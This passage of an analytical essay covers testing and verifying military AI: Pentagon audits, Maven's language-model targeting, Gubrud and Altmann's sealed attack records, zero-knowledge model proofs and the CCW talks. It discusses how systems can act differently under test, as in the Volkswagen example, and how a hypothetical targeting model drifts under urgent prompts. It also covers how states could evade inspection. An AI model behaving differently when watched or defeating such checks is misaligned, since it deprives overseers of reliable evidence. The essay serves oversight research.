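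The cuts may have had reasons beyond the official one. Military Times' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (2025) cites several unnamed sources who linked them partly to DOT&E's decision to oversee Golden Dome, the planned national missile shield. Officials had worried that the office would slow the programme and make it more expensive. One source said DOT&E had heard that the programme "needed to be successful for Mr. Trump". The sources also described long-standing tensions between DOT&E and the armed services. Nobody has confirmed their account on the record.

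### The October 2026 audit of AI projects

GAO examined the Pentagon's broader AI safeguards in *Artificial Intelligence*, a report dated 14 October 2026. The Pentagon's Responsible AI policy is meant to make systems safe and trustworthy so that troops will adopt them faster. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office writes the guidance, and the armed services and defence agencies have to apply it. They had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, including automatic target recognition.

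In GAO's survey of ten projects, seven officials expected monitoring after deployment and three were unsure, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Nine of the ten organisations had set up oversight bodies or begun to. Four officials said that none of their project's requirements matched the six Responsible AI tenets in the Pentagon's 2021 memo.

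Almost any system that identifies targets has some operational risk, so the four teams that had found none may not have looked hard enough. The six officials whose teams had identified risks weren't necessarily running the more dangerous projects.

The Responsible AI Division, the office responsible for helping these teams, had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026, and officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest while the department was restructuring it. A council where officials were supposed to share problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were still unfinished. A GAO representative told NPR, in a story KJZZ published, that the Pentagon had agreed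 to GAO's recommendations on staffing and on a charter for the council but had carried out neither by 22 October.

The survey ran from June to August 2025, so it mostly describes conditions before the Pentagon's latest push for speed.

### New models within 30 days

In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted an AI strategy that calls for an "AI-first" force. According to a 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, a defence and security website, the strategy sets a target of adopting frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, within 30 days of their release. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing requirements not set by law. Because Directive 3000.09 is a policy rather than a law, the board could perhaps waive its testing rules too, though no such waiver appears to be public.

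The old approval process was too slow for this kind of software. Certifying that a system is secure enough for a military network can take 12 to 18 months. Companies release new models every few months, so a company might have replaced a model several times before it was approved.

A month is enough for some useful testing if the test cases and markers are ready. Six experts working eight hours a day for 22 days, at ten minutes a case, could mark 6,336 cases. If they found no serious errors, the three-over-n rule would give an upper bound of about one in 2,100 on the serious error rate, provided the cases were a random sample of real use. This schedule would leave no time for repairs or for a red team to search for ways to trick the system. War on the Rocks argues that the Pentagon lacks the staff, computers and test methods to evaluate models at this pace, and that it relies on benchmarks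 supplied by the companies that sell the models.

The January strategy also changed what the Pentagon means by Responsible AI, which, according to GAO, now includes using models free of company policies that might limit lawful military uses. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had insisted on limits for fully autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk. The department has a reasonable argument that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how to use weapons. But suppliers often know a model's weaknesses best, and a supplier that could lose its contract for refusing a use has less reason to warn against it.

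### Maven

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to detect and identify objects in images and video. According to War on the Rocks, US Central Command used the language model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. People decide on the strikes, according to the Pentagon, so Maven isn't an autonomous weapon system. How much checking they do still matters, and public accounts don't establish how many people reviewed those targets or for how long.

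Officials have talked about making 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour with Maven, or one every 3.6 seconds. If 20 officers shared the work, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That may be enough time to confirm a tank in an empty field, but not to find out who is inside a building.

The most recent public test figures are from 2024, when Maven correctly identified 60 per cent of objects and human analysts identified 84 per cent. Those tests measured image recognition, so they are weak evidence of how well Claude ranks targets. They also predate the Iran campaign, and the software may have improved a great deal since. War on the Rocks also cites a benchmark on which frontier models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions, but a model working from military records may do much better or worse.

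Language models can also fail in ways that image recognition doesn't. In another of Kwik's hypothetical cases, a model that advises on targets passes its tests but then begins to approve civilian ones, because hurried officers phrase their questions urgently and the model then favours speed over accuracy. Testers could look for this by asking the same questions in calm and urgent wording and comparing the answers. The Pentagon may have done so with Maven, but it hasn't published any such test.

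### British rules and Chinese concerns

Britain's Ministry of Defence published a single rulebook for military AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. It covers an AI system from planning through verification and use, and requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. Its directive part is mandatory within the ministry. By contrast, Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, described the Pentagon's tenets as "a memo".

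A stronger rule doesn't guarantee better testing, and JSP 936 doesn't set a numerical limit for wrongful attacks. Britain also has no close equivalent of DOT&E, which has a legal duty to test weapons independently and report to Congress. Additional Protocol I requires Britain to review whether new weapons are lawful, but Britain doesn't routinely publish the reviews. Outsiders can therefore read good guidance for British teams but find little evidence of whether the teams have followed it.

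China publishes much less about its testing, but its specialists have discussed the problem. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare. The specialists who wrote them worried about scarce military data, whether commanders could trust AI, and how difficult it is to test. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its testers have little combat data of their own. The articles express the views of individual specialists, not government policy, and some may exaggerate problems to attract funding. Even so, they cast doubt on the claims that China has solved the testing problem and that only caution is holding America back.

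### The argument for speed

The strongest reason to test less is that delay can kill people. Suppose enemy missiles kill five civilians a week in a city, and the munition would prevent those deaths by destroying the launchers. Ten more weeks of testing would lead to 50 deaths. Suppose also that the tests would cut wrongful attacks from one mission in 100 to one in 1,000, and that each wrongful attack kills three people. If the army flies 5,000 missions, the tests prevent about 135 deaths and are worth the delay. If it flies only 1,000, they prevent about 27, fewer than the 50 caused by the delay.

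This calculation leaves out the law, which doesn't excuse an unlawful attack on civilians just because the army has saved others. It also assumes that nobody knows the results until the ten weeks are over, although early tests often find the worst faults. But it shows that more testing isn't always safer. An army defending a city has a much better case for hurrying than one preparing for a war that may never happen.

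Those who want to move quickly also argue that rivals won't wait. Hegseth said in January 2026 that military AI would be a race, and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". On 30 September he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command for drones and robots. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. The milestones she lists include choosing a commander, creating careers in robotics and seeking new purchasing powers from Congress, but none concerns testing.

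Armies also learn things from using a weapon that they can't learn from tests, as combat data from missile defence and from Ukraine has shown. An army that waits for perfect evidence may learn more slowly than one that fields a weapon, watches it closely and corrects it. This argument holds only if the army does watch closely, and three of GAO's ten officials couldn't confirm that this happens.

Regan and Davidovic worry that if one state announces that AI will give it a decisive advantage, others may field weapons before testing them properly, which gives the first state a reason to hurry too. They recommend less talk of an arms race and more openness about how states test. This might reduce the pressure, but a state that tests more carefully can't be sure that its rivals will do the same.

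### Incentives and distrust

Hegseth said of buying weapons, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". In other words, the Pentagon would rather waste money on some failed programmes than leave troops without weapons they need. That makes sense for prototypes. But when officials skip tests to save time, faults the tests would have found reach the battlefield, which increases operational risk too.

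The people who decide how much to test a weapon don't suffer most of the consequences of testing it too little. A programme manager who delays a weapon by six months will have to explain the delay to superiors and perhaps to Congress. If the manager skips the tests and the munition later attacks a bus, the passengers are the ones harmed, and the manager may have moved to another job. The benefits of a successful test programme are also hard to show, because they are mistaken attacks that didn't happen. This is why it matters that DOT&E doesn't answer to the programmes it examines.

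Skipping tests to field a weapon sooner can also be self-defeating, because troops may refuse to use a weapon they don't trust. Suppose one munition finds 90 per cent of launchers when crews use it, but they use it on only a third of suitable missions, so it finds about 30 per cent overall. A munition that finds only 60 per cent but that crews use every time will find twice as many. Owen Daniels, also of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Military Times that Responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI".

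Distrust can also make a weapon more dangerous. Patriot's commanders may have made their system more dangerous in this way, with the safeguard that Hawley blames for the F/A-18 shootdown. People can also trust a system too much, as a tired officer might if a language model writes confidently and supplies exact coordinates. Good tests help with both problems if the results reach the people who use the system.

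Testing isn't the only cause of delay. The Pentagon missed its own July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, even though it had already removed many barriers. War on the Rocks blames shortages of engineers, computers and usable data, as well as weak evaluation. Standing test teams with simulators and test cases ready would cost money but could speed up testing without making it less thorough.

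### The secrecy dilemma

Publishing a weapon system's weaknesses can help enemies as well as the people who oversee the system. DOT&E reported that America's midcourse missile defence can stop a small number of missiles that use simple countermeasures. Congress learned from this that the system needed work, but an enemy could also learn that it should build more missiles and better decoys.

On 30 July 2026 DOT&E withdrew 25 years of its unclassified annual reports from public view. The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports the Pentagon's explanation that enemies could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. That is a real danger, because a language model can read thousands of pages and match a radar fault in one report with a software delay in another. But anyone who downloaded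 the reports earlier still has them, so removing old reports protects much less than withholding new ones would.

Readers now need a military access card to see DOT&E's reports. Greg Williams of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that the 1983 law creating the office and another from 2011 clearly require it to make unclassified reports public. The Pentagon described the restriction as a security measure and said that authorised defence partners still have access. Officials briefly removed the reports after 11 September 2001 but continued to give printed copies to news organisations.

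Secrecy protects troops only until the enemy finds the weakness, so whether it is better than publication depends on how quickly the army makes the repair. Suppose the enemy would take 60 days to find a flaw in the munition. If the army keeps the flaw secret and repairs it in 90 days, the enemy can exploit it for 30 days. If the army publishes the flaw and public pressure shortens the repair to 45 days, the enemy can exploit it for all 45, so secrecy is better. But if the secret repair would take 200 days because nobody outside the army is pressing for it, the enemy can exploit the flaw for 140 days, and publication is better. Patriot's persistent misclassification of aircraft showed that long delays are realistic.

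The army can shorten the exposure in either case by grounding the munition or restricting its use until the repair is ready. It is more likely to do so if outsiders know about the flaw. If the flaw leads to attacks on civilians, secrecy also keeps people under the flight path from knowing about a danger the army has already measured.

A government can publish some facts and withhold others. If it reported that a munition attacked dummy buses in 3 of 200 red-team trials, the public would learn a lot and an enemy fairly little. Describing the paint scheme that fooled the munition would help an enemy much more than it would inform the public. The figure alone would reveal that a trick exists, but a competent enemy would probably assume that anyway. Regan and Davidovic suggest that states publish how they test their weapons but leave out the technical details, as the United States does with its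 legal reviews. Outsiders could then judge the method, but they would not know whether a particular weapon passed.

Auditors and members of Congress with security clearances can examine the details on the public's behalf. This oversight depends on auditors having enough staff and on officials letting them publish their conclusions. Earlier in 2026, defence officials blocked the public release of GAO's annual report on the F-35 fighter for the first time in more than 20 years.

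## Whether one state could check another's weapons

Auditors and legislators can at least ask for the test results of weapons their own government buys, but a rival government can't, even though its soldiers and civilians may have to face those weapons. If two states agree that a person must approve every strike, or that munitions like the launcher hunter may attack only military vehicles, each will want evidence that the other is complying.

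### Why missiles and chemicals are easier

Under New START, a nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. Inspectors could pick a missile and count its warheads. Long-range missiles are hard to hide and take years to build. Chemical weapons are easier to hide, but nerve agents leave traces that inspectors can detect by taking samples at a factory.

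Autonomy is mostly a matter of software, so the same drone can wait for a pilot's approval in the morning and choose its own targets in the afternoon. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, written for a group of researchers who campaign for robot arms control, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) pointed out that a ban on all armed vehicles without crews would be simple to verify, because inspectors could see that a vehicle had no room for a crew. A treaty that allows remote control and bans only the machine's own decision to fire is much harder to check. Many armed drones already carry good sensors and general-purpose computers, so converting one might take only new software or a changed setting. An inspector who found no autonomous mode could not rule out that the drone would have one the next day.

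The definition that a UN expert group settled on in September 2026 depends on what a weapon can do, not what its makers designed it for. According to a UN transcript, the group's chair explained this hours before the group adopted its report. He also said a weapon still counts if people choose only a class of targets and the machine picks the individual objects, so the definition includes the launcher hunter. An army can't escape the definition by leaving the autonomous mode switched off. But to clear a weapon, an inspector would have to show that no such mode exists anywhere in its software, which Gubrud and Altmann consider "virtually impossible".

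### What an outsider could examine

An inspector can settle a few questions by examining the hardware. A munition with fuel for 20 minutes can't search for two hours, and a drone with no onboard computer can't recognise targets. A software update can't change these limits. But an inspector can't tell from the hardware whether a munition confuses buses with launchers.

Reading the software would be more direct, if the other state allowed it. But learned software has no readable rules, and Thompson showed with his compiler that clean source code may not match what the machine runs. States also guard their code. Türkiye, a large exporter of armed drones, stated for the record that the expert group's report should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data.

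A state could instead demonstrate its weapon to foreign observers, but it would choose the range, the targets and the software version. Volkswagen showed how misleading a demonstration can be when it sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and fully cleaned the exhaust only during the test. In 2015 American regulators announced that some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers had discovered the excess by measuring emissions in ordinary traffic, but foreign inspectors can't take similar measurements of a weapon in ordinary use.

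Battlefield evidence is harder to stage. Investigators can establish that a munition hit a bus, and may recover parts of the munition, but may be unable to tell whether a person chose the bus. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces allied with Libya's government had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 loitering munitions, which could attack without a link to an operator, against retreating troops. The panel did not establish that the munitions had chosen their own targets. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), public information still doesn't always show how much people were involved in a particular attack.

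### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed that states keep evidence that a person ordered each attack by a remotely controlled weapon, rather than try to prove what a weapon can't do.

1. The operator's console records the video and data on the screen, the operator's commands, and a camera view of the operator's hands on the controls. It also records codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. These could be stored in physical keys without which the weapon won't work.
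2. The part of this data from just before and during the orders to select and attack the target becomes the record of the attack. The state keeps it.
3. A device on the console stores the time of the order and a hash of the record. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one bit of the file produces a different hash. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because, unlike a black box, its hardware and software are open to everyone.
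4. The glass box on the console sends the hash and the time to another on the weapon. That one also records when the weapon fired, along with a hash of the weapon's own data.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically to check the boxes and copy the hashes and times into an archive.
6. If there is enough evidence to suspect that a weapon chose its own target, the organisation asks the state for the record of that attack, recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the archive.

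With a modern 256-bit hash, the chance that an altered record would match is about 1 in 10⁷⁷, so a state couldn't rewrite the record undetected after an embarrassing strike. The times also have to fit, because an order that the console issued after the weapon fired can't have caused the shot.

The archive would contain no pictures or coordinates, but the times alone would show a thief when and how often a state attacked. Gubrud and Altmann are therefore a little optimistic when they say that a thief would find only "gibberish".

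### How a state could cheat

A matching hash proves that nobody has changed the record since the glass box sealed it, but the record may have been false from the start. A state could let software choose the targets while feeding staged video to the console, and the box would seal the fake record just as securely. Gubrud and Altmann accept that proving that a particular person gave a command is difficult. Their scheme would still make cheating laborious and risky, since the staged video would have to match what the weapon hit, and anyone who helped to stage it could reveal the deception.

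It would be simpler for a state to keep some weapons off the register and give them no boxes. An investigator might notice that the archive had no entry for the time of a known strike, but would first have to know which state had fired.

A state may not need to cheat, because an operator who approves every target the software marks will still produce a perfect record of human approval. The record would at least show how long each approval took, and if it was usually two seconds, few investigators would call that human control. Gubrud and Altmann wanted a stricter standard that would require commanders to hold fire unless they can judge a target without relying on machine recognition. An army that uses a system like Maven to find its targets would probably reject that standard.

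Enemy action weakens the evidence further. Jamming can stop the console's code from reaching the weapon, so a missing code may mean either a violation or a bad link. A cheating state could therefore blame the enemy. The launcher hunter would also destroy its own glass box on impact. Unless it had already transmitted its data, only the console's half of the evidence would remain.

Under the proposal, the treaty organisation opens records only when it has grounds for suspicion. Random checks would be better at exposing occasional cheating. If 1 per cent of a state's attacks were secretly autonomous, and their records would fail an examination, opening 299 records at random would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. This is the three-over-n rule again. But a state at war is unlikely to show foreigners the details of 299 attacks.

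Gubrud and Altmann designed the scheme to verify human control, not compliance. If a person orders an attack on an ambulance, the record will still show that a human was in control. If a weapon may lawfully choose its own targets, there is no order for each target to record. A state could still use the same seals before launch, to seal the munition's search area, time limit and target type, together with a hash of its software. After a disputed strike, it could open them to show what the munition's orders had been and that it was running the version that had passed the tests.

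### Proofs about secret software

Cryptographers have since worked on ways to prove facts about software without revealing it. In 2024 Tobin South and colleagues described how the owner of a machine-learning model could prove the model's score on a public set of tests while keeping its internal numbers secret. They used zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a claim is true without revealing anything else. A state could use one to show that its recognition software had correctly rejected 9,990 of 10,000 pictures of buses.

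If the state knew the test pictures in advance, it could train the model on them until it passed. Inspectors could prevent this by choosing the pictures only after the state had deposited a hash of the finished model. They would still need a trustworthy device on the munition to confirm that it flew with the same model. These proofs also take far more computing than running the model does. Even a good score on the pictures is weak evidence that the model would see through an enemy's next disguise.

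Other recent proposals focus on the computers that companies and states use to develop AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six ways to check rules on large-scale AI, including security features in the chips and monitoring devices attached to them. These methods suit data centres of specialised chips. A munition's recognition software can run on a small processor, and engineers can probably train it without a giant data centre, so most of the methods would not detect it. The paper also suggests whistleblower programmes, which could work for weapons as well.

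### Inspections that help the enemy

An inspection thorough enough to convince a rival could also show the rival how to defeat the weapon. To find out whether the munition attacks disguised buses, foreign inspectors would have to try many disguises. Any disguise that fooled the munition would be evidence of a fault, but the inspectors' state could also use it in a future war. Inspectors with their own copy of the software would have the same advantage as the researchers who beat KataGo.

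A state will therefore prefer to offer an inspection that reveals little, such as one limited to 30 flights. That is far too few to show that wrongful attacks are rare. Showing that would take thousands of flights, and by then the inspectors would know the weapon very well.

Neutral inspectors who reported only pass or fail would reduce the risk. Both states would have to trust them to keep the details secret, and a pass would mean little to a rival who didn't know how hard the tests were. The dilemma is less serious for simple limits. A state could let foreigners check a proof that the munition never starts a dive after its time limit, because an enemy could do little with that knowledge.

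### The expert group's text

States discuss these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. Between 2024 and 2026 a group of government experts, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a set of non-binding elements for a possible instrument. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week.

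GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December 2025 draft, says that states "should" conduct legal reviews of autonomous weapons. Judging by Türkiye's statement on the day of adoption, the paragraph on legal reviews used "must" by then. But Türkiye, which isn't a party to Additional Protocol I, said it understood "must" to apply only to the extent of each state's existing obligations.

The December draft also called for reviews of modifications that significantly affect how a weapon chooses targets. France listed legal reviews of modified systems among the matters missing from the adopted report, and the United States said the group had run out of time to agree on when and how to review modifications. The omission is serious for weapons whose software may change every few weeks.

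On testing, the December draft asked states to make sure people understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects, partly through tests that include "realistic simulations" of its use. The July 2026 draft referred to realistic and variable operational environments, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Another draft left out "realistic" before "simulations", and a United Nations transcript records that Australia asked the chair to restore it. France also listed the technical characteristics of tests among the missing matters, so a state would get little help in deciding how many trials to run or what kind of enemy to test against.

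Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement the campaign delivered to the group in March, warned against relying on such simulations. It argued that they can only indicate how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave, and can't reliably test more complex ones. Being deterministic, which means always responding to the same input in the same way, isn't really what separates the two, because a deterministic image classifier can still fail unpredictably on a slightly different picture. But the campaign is right that simulations are weak evidence that complex software has no faults.

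The group also struggled over predictability. The Red Cross describes the July draft as requiring weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair removed the word "adequate" in one revision because it was ambiguous, and extended predictability from a weapon's operation to its effects. On 3 September he announced that states would now ensure that a weapon's effects can be understood, because it is difficult to ensure that anyone does understand them, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He described the adopted report in similar terms. A state could arguably meet this requirement by providing a good manual, even if its commanders never read it.

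The December draft would have banned manufacturing or stockpiling weapons that nobody could use lawfully, but the chair removed that paragraph on 3 September. Some states objected to "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened existing law. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. The deletion matters for verification because arms inspectors usually check factories and stockpiles. Even the December draft did not provide for inspections. It encouraged states to exchange information on legal reviews voluntarily and left each state to investigate its own incidents.

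### The November 2026 mandate

The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on Saturday 21 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). The conference instead gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, Anews reported. Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reported that the parties settled on "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate".

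RTS reported that the United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Russia had said in September that it saw no convincing arguments for further restrictions and that states should choose their own forms of human control. If each state sets its own standard, other states have no common rule to check its weapons against. The United States wanted more work on how existing law applies, and proposed voluntary exchanges about how states implement it. These exchanges could build some confidence, but each state would choose what to disclose.

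The Red Cross wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and would restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and missiles. A tank rarely changes status, but a civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be civilian again by the time a weapon strikes it. The launcher hunter's stated design could satisfy this restriction, but only tests could show whether the weapon leaves buses alone.

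Support for a treaty is broad. By August, more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate based on the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations, the Red Cross said. Austria argued in September that more discussion without a negotiating mandate would not resolve the remaining disputes.

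These states could try to write a treaty outside the convention, where neither the United States nor Russia could block it. South Africa, which also wants negotiations, warned that this could deepen divisions. A stricter treaty without the major military powers would also not cover many of the weapons that most need checking. Even inside the convention, procedural disputes prevented the November conference from reviewing how well the parties follow its existing rules.

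### Rules that nobody can fully verify

States regularly respect some weapons bans that have no inspection system. Gubrud and Altmann cite the bans on expanding bullets, fragments that X-rays can't detect, and blinding lasers. For landmines, a network of non-governmental organisations does much of the monitoring. But armies gave up little by renouncing blinding lasers. Gubrud and Altmann concede that some autonomous weapons could be very important militarily, which would make cheating more tempting.

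The need for testing makes it riskier to cheat on a ban. Gubrud and Altmann argue that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive trials in autonomous mode, and that a state would find it hard to hide such a large programme. Thousands of test flights would involve many people who could reveal it. From a satellite, though, an autonomous flight looks just like a remotely piloted one. A state that cared only about hitting launchers could also skip the trials that check whether the weapon mistakes buses for them. States that secretly evade a ban may therefore end up with especially badly tested weapons.

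Weak checks can still be useful if they are repeated. If a secret programme has a 20 per cent chance of exposure each year, it has a 67 per cent chance of exposure within five years. This assumes that each year's chance is independent of the others. If the state has found a method that leaves no evidence, five years of checks may be no more likely to expose the programme than one.

A rule can also change what happens inside a state that accepts it. Gubrud and Altmann want national laws that punish violations and require soldiers and citizens to report them and refuse to take part. An engineer who objects to an autonomous mode has a stronger position if the mode is illegal. Such laws would work better in countries with independent courts and newspapers, so they could restrain some states much more than their rivals.

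Rules about visible behaviour avoid many of these problems. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their warships should behave near each other. Neither had to inspect the other's ships, because each crew could see what the other was doing, and both navies wanted to avoid an accidental battle. A similar rule could cover the patrol boats that might start shooting because each misreads the other's approach. If two navies agreed that uncrewed boats must stay 500 metres from foreign warships, each could check the distance on its own radar without seeing the other's software.
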